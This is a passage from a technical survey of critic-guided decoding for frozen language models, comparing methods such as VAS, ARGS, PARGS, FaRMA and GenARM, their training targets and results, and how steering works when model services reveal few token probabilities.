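Further rounds brought no major improvement. The second round also enlarged the training set, so its gain might come partly from having more examples. The comparison lacks a control in which the second batch comes from the frozen model alone.

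In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) let the guided model write the whole answer in later rounds. They sampled four answers per prompt. On dialogue, with the critic choosing among blocks of text, the average reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. On summaries, the second round raised the reward only from 4.25 to 4.3. They estimate that four samples and two rounds took eight times the training compute of FUDGE or VAS.

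When the guided model finishes the answers, the critic's labels measure how well that model does from each prefix, without subtracting the KL cost of the guidance. Suppose the frozen model succeeds 30% of the time from one prefix and 60% from another, while strong guidance succeeds almost every time from both. Labels from guided answers would be close to 1 for each, so the critic would no longer favor the second. With Q♯'s labels, the soft values at η = 0.1 are 0.88 and 0.95, which still favor the second prefix by a factor of two. Liu and colleagues' gains don't contradict this, because they used graded rewards, where guided answers can still differ in quality.

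A third approach takes the openings from several models. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it for competition maths. The researchers sampled 14 solutions to each problem from DeepSeek models of four sizes, cut each solution at four random places, and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish it from each cut. This gave 56 completions per problem and, after they removed problems with no correct completion, about 2.5 million in total. They labelled every token after the cut with the final outcome, so they didn't have to define where a step begins. Earlier critics of reasoning needed a label for each step, from a person, another model or repeated completions.

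Their critic, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, predicts whether a solution will be correct, wrong, or still unfinished at the length limit. Its score is the probability of a correct solution, since wrong and unfinished ones both earn zero. When it guided the 1.5-billion-parameter model in blocks of 4,096 tokens, with a weighted vote over the final answers, average accuracy on four competitions was 45.7%, compared with 39.7% for an ordinary majority vote over the same number of samples. Because the smallest model wrote the last part of every training solution, the critic predicts that model's success even when it guides a larger one.

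*KARL* (2026) applies the same kind of critic to an agent that searches for information. Its 4-billion-parameter critic learns from the agent's own attempts, with a cross-entropy loss at every token. At each step of a new task, the program samples several continuations and keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of success. The developers had already trained the agent by reinforcement learning, but its weights stay fixed while the critic guides it.

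### One candidate or the whole vocabulary?

A critic can score next tokens in two ways. A single-score critic takes the prefix plus one candidate token and returns one number. A whole-vocabulary critic takes only the prefix and returns a number for every possible next token. The whole-vocabulary critic needs one pass per position, while a naive implementation of the single-score critic needs a separate pass for each of tens of thousands of candidates.

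The whole-vocabulary design is harder to train because each token has its own weights in the last layer. Han and colleagues tried it with Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Rare tokens seldom appear in the training answers, so their weights barely change and their scores can be arbitrary. Guidance may then promote a token whose high score is meaningless. A single-score critic avoids this problem because it takes the candidate token as ordinary input and can use the representation of that token learned in pretraining.

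Bad scores for rare tokens may also spoil the training targets. Han and colleagues compared using an exact average score over possible next tokens as the target, as in CD-Q, with using the score of the one token in the sampled answer. The exact average did much worse, even though it should have been less noisy. They suspect this is because it includes the unreliable scores of rare tokens, which sampling mostly avoids.

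Two fixes helped. The first applied the scores only to the tokens to which the frozen model gave the highest probabilities. Performance changed little for shortlists of up to about 2,000 tokens and declined for longer ones. The second was a dueling network, which predicts one value for the prefix and adds a separate adjustment for each token. The adjustments start at zero, so a token that rarely occurs in training keeps roughly the value of the prefix. This worked much better than the plain design, and training the two parts separately worked better still, but neither version matched the single-score critic. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the single-score design was ahead by only about one point.

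A shortlist also makes the single-score critic practical to run. Zhou and colleagues scored only the frozen model's 20 most likely tokens, which in early trials worked about as well as scoring every token. They fed the prefix and all 20 candidates to the critic together and blocked attention between the candidates, so one extra pass produced all 20 scores. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), on steering the written reasoning of models that control robots, stores and reuses the critic's calculations for the prefix, so scoring a candidate takes one pass over the new token alone.

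VAS gives tokens outside the shortlist the average score of the shortlisted tokens. Performance dropped considerably when Han and colleagues left this step out, because a missing score acts as a score of zero. If the shortlisted tokens all score about −2, for example, guidance would shift probability towards the unlikely, unscored tokens.

### Critics that read other attempts

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, late 2026) adds other rollouts on the same problem, each marked with its reward, to the critic's input instead of changing the target. A critic given only a prefix has to infer both what a correct answer looks like and how the model is likely to continue. The average reward of the added rollouts estimates the value at the start, and the rollouts show which lines of reasoning tend to succeed.

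The researchers generated 32 rollouts per problem with Qwen3-1.7B and trained the critic with a cross-entropy loss on each rollout's outcome. To test it, they took nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 solutions and estimated the true value at each point from eight fresh completions. The table gives the squared errors.

| Critic reads | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
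| Only the problem and prefix | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Other rollouts and their rewards as well | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The ordinary critic did very badly in the middle. Always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25, because the true value lies between zero and one. The improvement is large, but the baseline is weak and the test covers only 144 points.

The critic must not be given the outcome of the solution it is scoring. When the researchers gave the critic that solution together with its reward, training loss fell to zero because the critic copied the reward to every token. Its scores did not correlate with those of the properly trained critic.

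Manvi and colleagues used the critic's values in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to update Qwen's weights rather than steer a frozen model. When each token's credit came entirely from changes in the critic's value, accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths competition rose from 9.5% to 29.3%. The same procedure with an ordinary critic reached 11.5%. Once trained, the model works without the critic.

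Using such a critic for guided decoding would require several scored attempts at the user's problem. This is possible when a reward model or software tests can score the attempts immediately, but not for a maths problem whose answer is unknown. The critic would also have to read all the attempts, each of which could be up to 32,000 tokens long in these experiments.

In one check relevant to critics for frozen models, they used the in-context critic's predictions as labels to train a second critic, which received only the problem and the prefix, as a steering critic normally would. These labels were much less noisy than final rewards, but on new problems the two critics' scores had a correlation of only 0.57. Adding the correct answer to the second critic's input raised this to 0.70. Cleaner labels alone may therefore not be enough, because some of what determines a prefix's value is hard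 for a small critic to infer from the text so far.

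## Can a reward model built for finished answers judge unfinished ones?

With the usual training, most reward models for finished answers judge unfinished ones little better than chance, because nothing in that training teaches them to score prefixes sensibly. Changing the training helps a good deal. Ready-made reward models are plentiful, and using one to estimate the value of a prefix would avoid the work of training a critic on the frozen model's rollouts.

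### The shortcut

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of complete answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. Writing $y^w$ for the preferred answer and $y^l$ for the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\ell_{\text{BT}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer. If the apologetic reply about the parcel scores 2 and the curt one scores 0, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The network produces an output at every token, but the loss uses only the output at the end of each answer.

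Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, trained a reward model this way and then applied it to prefixes. At each position, the program takes the frozen model's most likely tokens, appends each one to the prefix $s$, and computes

$$\text{score}(z) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s) + \frac{1}{\eta}\, r(s,z)$$

It then picks the highest-scoring token or samples according to the scores. This is the usual rule for guided decoding, with the reward model's output in place of $Q$.

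The frozen model in the ARGS experiments was a LLaMA-7B already fine-tuned on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model picked the preferred reply in 74.6% of held-out pairs. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the guided reply at least as good as the one from greedy search 64.3% of the time, and at least as good as the one from top-k sampling 54.3% of the time. Both figures count ties in favour of ARGS, so it may not have beaten top-k sampling more often than it lost. The average reward was 19.6% higher than with greedy search, but the same reward model both guided the replies and scored them.

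Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), used a similar decoding rule but trained their critic differently. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and another copy on product and film reviews labelled by sentiment. There were no preference pairs. For a text of $l$ tokens with label $\hat r$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{RAD}} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

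where $r_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens. Every prefix counts, and later ones count more. In a 20-token comment, the second half carries 74% of the weight. RAD's critic is therefore a close relative of CD-FUDGE, except that people, not the frozen model, wrote its training texts. It still steered well. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text from GPT-2 Large, RAD had the lowest average maximum toxicity of any method tested, including several that retrain the model.

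### What the loss on full answers leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on complete answers may give a prefix any score whatever. Suppose two reward models score texts about the late parcel as follows:

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "We are sorry, your parcel is late." (preferred) | 2 | 2 |
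| "Your parcel is late." (rejected) | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix "We" | 1.5 | −1 |
| Prefix "Your" | 0.2 | 3 |

Both models have a loss of 0.13, because the loss depends only on the first two rows. If the frozen model is equally likely to start with either word and η = 1, it starts with "We" 79% of the time when guided by model A, but with "Your" 98% of the time when guided by model B, which leads it toward the reply that people rejected.

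The proof treats an answer's score as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training determines the total but not how it is split among them. In the extreme case, the last token contributes the whole reward, every earlier prefix scores zero, and guidance changes nothing until the answer is almost finished.

Rashid and colleagues group RAD with ARGS as methods that learn only from full answers. This is wrong, because RAD's loss covers every prefix. Elsewhere in the paper they distinguish the two methods. There they describe RAD as distilling a full-answer reward model, although RAD's labels came from people.

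The theorem is about what the loss permits. A real network computes its prefix scores with the same weights as its final scores, so the prefix scores might still be sensible. One reason to doubt this is that the network was trained only on finished texts. For example, "Your parcel is late." is a poor complete reply but a reasonable opening if an apology follows, and the network has learned to score it as a complete reply.

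### Are the prefix scores really noise?

Nikulkov (2026) tested this most directly in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, by training reward models of several sizes on a public set of preference pairs and measuring how often they picked the better answer from the first half of each. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models were right 48% to 60% of the time on half answers, where chance is 50%, and 84% to 94% on full answers.

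Rashid and colleagues had two human judges compare pairs of summaries cut off at various lengths. The reward model agreed with them on 50% of pairs at a quarter of the length, 43% at half and 50% at three quarters, compared with 80% for full summaries. With only 40 pairs in all, this comparison could detect only a very large effect.

Other measurements look more favourable. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive correlation between a reward model's scores for partial and complete answers. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 for the first 100 tokens, but some answers were shorter than that, so their "partial" and final scores were identical. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) also found positive correlations among answers to the same prompt, which can't be explained by some prompts getting higher scores throughout.

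These results can all be true. The correlations compare a model's score for part of an answer with its own score for the whole, and the two texts overlap more as the prefix grows. Nikulkov's test compares the partial score with what people preferred. A moderate correlation may be enough to drop the worst of many half-written answers, but ARGS needs much more accurate scores because it compares prefixes that differ only in their last token. An error that hardly affects a correlation across whole answers could easily be larger than the difference in score between two such prefixes.

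### Training on partial pairs

The remedy of Rashid and colleagues, which they call PARGS, is to cut both answers in a pair to the same length $i$ and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the pieces:

$$\ell_i = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^w_{\le i}) - r(x,y^l_{\le i})\big)$$

Each partial answer gets the label of the full answer it came from. People never compare the partial answers themselves, and the label will often look wrong, for instance when the rejected answer goes wrong only in its last sentence. The labels are still usable as long as the critic is trained on enough pairs, just as a final reward is a noisy but usable label for a prefix.

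Their lemma states what the critic learns with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network:

$$\sigma\big(r(x,p_1) - r(x,p_2)\big) = P_{\text{data}}\big(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x, p_1, p_2\big)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are answers in the dataset that begin with the prefixes $p_1$ and $p_2$. The difference between two prefix scores gives the chance that an answer starting the first way beats one starting the second way. That chance depends on who wrote the answers in the dataset, and the frozen model may continue the same prefixes quite differently.

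The lemma is also slightly too strong, because one number per prefix can't always reproduce these chances. Suppose answers that begin with prefix A all have a quality of 0, and those that begin with C all have a quality of 1, so C beats A 73% of the time. Answers that begin with B are either far better or far worse than both, with equal odds, so B beats A half the time and C half the time. To match B's results, all three prefixes would need the same score, but then C would beat A only half the time instead of 73%. The trained critic can therefore only approximate these chances.

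Rashid and colleagues had GPT-4 compare PARGS with other ways of guiding the same frozen models. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for PARGS.

| Task and frozen model | Against ARGS | Against CD | Against best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-2 Large | 73 / 0 / 27 | 75 / 0 / 25 | 55 / 0 / 45 |
| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama 2 7B | 49 / 11 / 40 | 52 / 8 / 40 | 36 / 11 / 53 |
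| UltraFeedback instructions, Zephyr 7B | 42 / 23 / 35 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 29 / 19 / 52 |

PARGS clearly beats ARGS on summaries, partly because it samples its tokens while ARGS takes the highest-scoring one. Scored by a separate reward model, the summaries averaged 1.57 for ARGS, 2.06 for PARGS with greedy decoding and 2.36 for PARGS with sampling. On dialogue, the average reward for PARGS did not differ statistically significantly from that for ARGS or CD.

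ARGS also had a higher average reward than CD on all three tasks, even though CD trains its critic on prefixes and ARGS doesn't. A sound training target evidently doesn't guarantee a better critic.

### Scoring a prefix by its best continuation

A year later, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticised their own remedy, PARGS, in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Suppose the dataset contains three comparisons, in which the best answer beats a middling one and the middling one beats each of two bad ones. The best and bad answers share an opening, while the middling answer starts differently. Answers with the shared opening win only one comparison in three, so PARGS scores that opening lower than the middling answer's by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, even though the shared opening leads to the best answer.

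They make a similar objection to CD's average. After one opening, the frozen model is equally likely to write an answer worth 6 or one worth −6. After another, it always writes an answer worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so CD prefers the second opening, even though only the first can lead to the answer worth 6.

Their method, FaRMA, gives a prefix the score of its best possible continuation. Searching every continuation is impossible, so they impose a condition on neighbouring scores instead:

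$$V(x, y_{\le i}) = \max_{z} V(x, y_{\le i}, z)$$

If this equation holds at every position, the score of the best complete answer propagates back to the first token. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers and the squared difference between the equation's two sides, computed on prefixes of preferred answers. To find the maximum with less compute, the critic scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, which also makes generation much faster than with ARGS. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix scores higher than one that can lead to the best answer.

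The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for summaries and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia for dialogue, with critics of the same sizes. The table shows average rewards from a separate reward model.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| CD | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 1.80 |

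The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19, so FaRMA's lead on summaries is fairly convincing, but on dialogue FaRMA is level with PARGS and CARDS. CARDS has the frozen model write short segments and resamples each one until an ordinary reward model's score passes a threshold. Its good results suggest that an ordinary reward model judges coherent segments better than single tokens. But a method with a high average reward can still produce odd text. One CARDS reply to a question about being morally good turns into a passage on an HIV protein.

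### Writing the reward as token probabilities

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, keep the loss on complete answers and change the form of the reward instead. Their critic is itself a language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward for an answer is its log-probability under that model:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \ln \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The critic is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on this sum, multiplied by a constant that the guidance strength can absorb. Because the critic is a language model, it scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass.

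To derive the decoding rule, put this reward into the ideal distribution over whole answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$ before rescaling. The exponential of a sum of logarithms is a product, so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_t \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\eta}$$

GenARM takes one factor of this product at a time and rescales it over the vocabulary:

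$$\pi(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\; \pi_r(z \mid s)^{1/\eta}$$

If the frozen model gives "is" and "will" equal odds and the critic gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the guided model writes "will" 80% of the time at η = 1 and 67% at η = 2.

The last step of the derivation is an approximation because it drops a factor from the exact next-token probability. That factor is the average of $\prod \pi_r^{1/\eta}$ over the frozen model's completions of the answer. Dropping it is harmless only if it is the same for every candidate token. If the critic scores "will" highly because of continuations that the frozen model almost never generates, the missing factor would have lowered the probability of "will".

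Xu and colleagues prove that the log-probability form loses nothing for complete answers. Any reward becomes a log-probability if you subtract $\ln \sum_{y} e^{r(x,y)}$, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and so changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal distribution. The form also removes the freedom that Rashid and colleagues found in ordinary reward models. Because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, the rewards of all complete answers determine every token's score:

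$$\ln \pi_r(z \mid s) = \ln\!\!\sum_{y \text{ starting } s,z}\!\! e^{r(x,y)} \;-\; \ln\!\!\sum_{y \text{ starting } s}\!\! e^{r(x,y)}$$

High-reward answers dominate these sums, so the score is a softened version of FaRMA's maximum. But real training data contain only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the scores for everything else depend on how the network generalises.

For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues used the LLaMA-7B model and the reward model that Khanov and colleagues had released, and GPT-4 judged replies to 300 HH-RLHF prompts. GenARM won 65% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%. It won 55% against CARDS and lost 40%. Against Transfer-Q, which extends each candidate token by 20 more tokens before scoring it, GenARM won 66% and lost 28%. All three of these other methods apply an ordinary reward model to partial text. The paper does not compare GenARM with CD or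 VAS, so we can't tell from it whether GenARM beats a critic trained on rollouts.

In a second test, 7-billion-parameter critics guided Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the instructions in AlpacaEval 2. GenARM beat both ARGS and best-of-16 head to head at every size. ARGS produced gibberish at its usual guidance strength of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues reduced the strength to 0.4. They suspect that the reward model's errors on partial text get worse as answers grow longer. *UniARM* (2026) extends GenARM's construction to several objectives at once.

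### Best continuation or expected continuation?

If guidance is supposed to stay close to the frozen model, the right score for a prefix is its soft value, which is an average over the frozen model's own completions. Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix's value shouldn't depend on the frozen model, because guidance is meant to improve that model, but their argument fails for this objective. A critic that ignores the frozen model does have a practical advantage, since it needs no new rollouts when someone replaces that model.

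The soft value lies between the two targets. It approaches the value of the best continuation the frozen model could write as η approaches zero, and the average value of the model's continuations as η grows. In the example with answers worth 6, −6 and 4, the soft value is higher for the risky opening when η is below about 3 and higher for the safe one when η is above that, so neither CD nor FaRMA is right at every η.

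The best continuation is a poor target when the frozen model is unlikely to write it. Suppose the risky opening leads to the answer worth 6 only 1% of the time and to the answer worth −6 otherwise. Let the two openings be equally likely and set η = 3. A best-continuation critic still scores the risky opening at 6, so the guided model chooses it 66% of the time. After that opening, guidance at this strength raises the chance of the good answer to only 36%. The average reward is 0.2, compared with 3.8 under CD's rule.

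A critic that perfectly scored each prefix by its best possible continuation would also give little guidance early in an answer. Almost any opening can lead to an excellent reply if the next words are "Sorry, let me start again", so almost every prefix would get nearly the same score. FaRMA's critic does steer early tokens, so it must be learning something less extreme than its stated target.

FaRMA's target is also hard to learn because it takes the highest score over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that never follow the given prefix in the training data. If the critic overrates one of these tokens, the maximum selects the error and passes it back to earlier prefixes. Han and colleagues had trouble with rare tokens even when they averaged over the vocabulary, and a maximum is more sensitive to a single bad score than an average.

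Nikulkov's results support scoring a partial answer by its expected continuation, at least for judging half-answers. The fix adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One pulls each prefix's score towards the model's score for the finished answer, and the other towards its score one token later, much like the regression and temporal-difference targets for critics. The table compares this with an ordinary reward model and with ImplicitPRM, an earlier method that, like GenARM, builds the reward from token log-probabilities. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on full answers, then on first halves.

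| Starting model | Ordinary | Log-probability | Expected final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 84.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |

The first halves of answers evidently contained plenty of information that ordinary training had not used. The log-probability form works well on first halves with small models but loses 6 to 11 points on full answers. Training towards the expected final score loses almost nothing on full answers and does best on first halves with the largest models. When a reply listed the Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 instead of 8, the repaired model's score dropped sharply at the mistake, while an ordinary model's scores fluctuated throughout.

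The expectation here averages over continuations like those in the preference data, so the critic may still misjudge what a particular frozen model will write next. Nikulkov used the repaired models to find errors in maths solutions and to train language models by reinforcement learning, but did not compare them with a best-continuation critic. FaRMA beat CD in average reward, but the two critics differ in their training data and output layer as well as their target. None of these papers changes only the target and measures how well the critic then steers the frozen model.

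## How can a scoring critic steer a model that reveals few or no token probabilities?

A scoring critic can steer such a model by choosing among texts sampled from it. If the service reveals the probabilities of the top few tokens, the critic can also reweight those, but in late 2026 the leading services seldom reveal them. The critic can choose among complete answers from any service that returns text. Choosing among partial answers takes fewer samples, but the service must be able to continue a half-written answer.

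### What model services return in late 2026

Services report token probabilities as logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of October 2026, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so neither can return log-probabilities. A developer who wants to reweight tokens from these models is therefore limited to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off.

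Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that the feature worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until requests suddenly began to fail. When J_Kvt asked on the same forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

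Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's service call Claude models. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and requests to make particular tokens more or less likely. Operators who can download and run a model's weights don't face these limits, because their own program computes every probability.

### The case for releasing logits

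Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, argue that providers should publish logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Customers could then do more than rewrite their prompts, and providers could still keep their weights secret. One of their examples is a company that wants product descriptions in its brand's style.

Their method, Plugin, trains a small language model to correct the frozen one. At each position, the frozen model gives a token $z$ the probability $b(z)$ and the small model gives it $r(z)$. The program multiplies the two and rescales:

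$$p(z) = \frac{b(z)\,r(z)}{\sum_{z'} b(z')\,r(z')}$$

Training raises $p$ for the token that comes next in the company's texts, and it changes only the small model's weights. Suppose the frozen model gives "parcel", "package" and "box" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, but a shop nearly always writes "package". If the small model has learned factors of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the combined probabilities are about 0.26, 0.72 and 0.03.

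Plugin's formula has the same form as GenARM's decoding rule at η = 1, but GenARM learns from preferences, without using the frozen model in training. Plugin's small model learns from example texts with the frozen model's probabilities already in the formula, so it only has to learn how the texts differ from the frozen model's predictions.

Hiranandani and colleagues justify the formula by treating the frozen model as if it had been trained on a corrupted copy of the company's texts, with some tokens replaced by others. A full correction would need a factor for every pair of tokens, or about 10 billion factors for a vocabulary of 100,000. They use only one factor per token, which the small model predicts separately at each position.

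The formula sums over the whole vocabulary, so Plugin can't be trained as described with a service that reveals probabilities for only the top few tokens. Plugin outperformed the other adaptation methods in tests on four text-generation datasets and three frozen models. The researchers needed access to those models' logits, so the results are evidence of what customers would gain from more access. Hiranandani and colleagues also mention that companies are reluctant to share private data with a fine-tuning service. Plugin only partly solves this problem, because training runs every example through the frozen model, and if that model is hosted, the examples must be sent to the provider.

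### Guidance with only the top five tokens

A critic can still help when a model reveals only a few token probabilities. When OpenAI published *Using logprobs* in 2023, its service returned at most five alternatives for each token. Han and colleagues tested VAS under this limit in 2024, using a 1-billion-parameter critic to guide GPT-3.5 in calling software tools. The critic reweighted only the five tokens the service returned. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3.5's score rose from 62.8% to 84.5%.

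For a single token, the best achievable value of the objective is $\eta \ln Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the reweighted probabilities before rescaling. With a short list, that sum covers only the listed tokens, so how much the best achievable value drops depends on which tokens the list omits.

Suppose the five visible tokens after "Your parcel" have a combined probability of 92%. The word "unfortunately" is not among them and has a probability of 1%. The critic scores it 0.9, because an apology usually follows, and scores every other token 0.3. At η = 0.1, a model with full guidance would write "unfortunately" 80% of the time and reach 0.46 on the objective. Guidance limited to the five visible tokens reaches only 0.29, slightly less than the unguided model's 0.31, because excluding the other tokens adds a divergence of $\ln(1/0.92) \approx 0.08$ without improving the score.

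This is probably less of a problem for tool calls than for ordinary prose. A tool call's fixed format leaves few plausible tokens at most positions, so the right token is likely to be in the top five.

A service can also apply a critic's scores without revealing any probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for an interface that long predates GPT-6, describes a logit bias setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. Adding a number to a logit multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that number, before rescaling. A bias of $Q(z)/\eta$ therefore produces exactly the guided decoding rule, at least for the tokens the program names. But the bias applies to the whole response, while the critic's scores change after each token. The program would therefore have to request one token at a time from a service that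 continues partial answers. It would also have to guess which tokens were worth scoring. OpenAI warns that support for such settings varies by model.

### Choosing among complete answers

When a service returns only text, the program can use samples in place of probabilities. The ideal distribution over whole answers is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$. Sampling from the frozen model accounts for the first factor, because the model produces each answer in proportion to its probability. If the program draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, the distribution of its pick approaches the ideal as N grows. Best-of-N is the limit as η goes to zero, where the program always picks the highest-scoring answer.

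For a reward of one or zero and an accurate critic, best-of-N succeeds if at least one sample is correct. When the frozen model succeeds on a fraction $p_0$ of its attempts, this happens with probability

$$1 - (1 - p_0)^N$$

If samples are independent, a model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten samples and a 99% chance in fifty. A model that is right 1% of the time has only about a 40% chance in fifty.

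The method also moves the output away from the frozen model's distribution rather slowly. If an answer scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the frozen model's answers, best-of-N makes it $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, assuming no ties. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers chosen gives the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Without ties, the divergence is 1.4 for ten samples, 2.9 for fifty and 5.9 for a thousand, so each further unit needs nearly three times as many samples. Ties can only lower these figures. Drawing a very large number of samples also makes it more likely that the winner is an answer the critic has overrated.

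Services differ in how easily they supply the samples. According to OpenAI, its older interface returns up to 128 answers per request and charges for the tokens in all of them. Anthropic's compatibility layer and Google's newer Interactions interface allow only one answer per request. LossFunctionary asked about missing settings in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* and was told that Google had removed alternative candidates so that developers get a single best answer. A program can still collect N samples from these interfaces by sending the same request N times.

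The answers also have to differ. Developers used to encourage this by raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more common. OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting when GPT-6 reasons, and Anthropic tells them to omit it for both Claude models in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. If fifty samples are nearly the same, the developer's main remaining option is to vary the prompt.

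### Choosing block by block

In blockwise selection, the critic repeatedly picks the best of K sampled continuations, each M tokens long. This is best-of-N when M is the length of the whole answer, and a choice among single sampled tokens when M is one. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded controlled decoding (CD) for longer answers, K = 6 matched best-of-50, so the frozen model wrote about six answers' worth of text instead of fifty.

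Choosing repeatedly reduces how much text the model must generate, because the divergence from each choice adds up along the answer. Each choice among six blocks can add at most $\ln 6 - 5/6 \approx 0.96$, so three choices allow a total of 2.9, the same as best-of-50. The program also avoids generating the rest of an answer when it discards a bad opening early.

These savings depend on how well the critic judges unfinished text. Length is a fairly easy test, and the same researchers' critics were less accurate than an ordinary reward model on helpfulness and harmlessness. For rewards like these, best-of-N with the reward model may well be worth the extra samples.

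Blockwise selection also needs a service that accepts the beginning of an answer and writes the rest, which developers call prefilling. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 reject such requests, and Anthropic recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead. A program could paste the partial answer into the prompt and ask the model to continue, but this changes the model's input, and the model might repeat or revise what it had already written.

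A critic can avoid this restriction when it guides an agent. Each step of an agent's task ends with an ordinary reply, usually a tool call, so the critic can choose among whole steps, as in *KARL*, without prefilling.

### BBox-Adapter: learning a score from examples

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *BBOX-ADAPTER*, designed a critic of only 100 to 300 million parameters for models that return nothing but text. They counted GPT-3.5 among these models, although Han and colleagues were able to use its top five probabilities that same year. The guided distribution over answers is

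$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{g(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $g$ is the critic's score and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Researchers call this an energy-based model, because it defines a distribution through a score for each whole text. It matches the ideal distribution above, with $g$ in place of $r/\eta$. The developer doesn't supply a reward, however, only examples of good answers, and the critic has to learn a score that makes the frozen model's answers resemble them.

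In training, the critic compares several answers to the same prompt. One is a good example, $y_+$, and the others come from the model. The loss is low when the critic gives the example the highest score:

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{g(x,y_+)}}{\sum_k e^{g(x,y_k)}}$$

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. An additional penalty on squared scores keeps training stable. Writing $p_{\text{target}}$ for the distribution that the good examples come from, the best possible score, up to a constant for each prompt, is

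$$g^*(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If an answer is four times as common among the examples as in the frozen model's output, its score is $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$, and guidance makes it four times as likely. The critic learns this ratio only by comparing texts, so the service doesn't have to reveal any probabilities.

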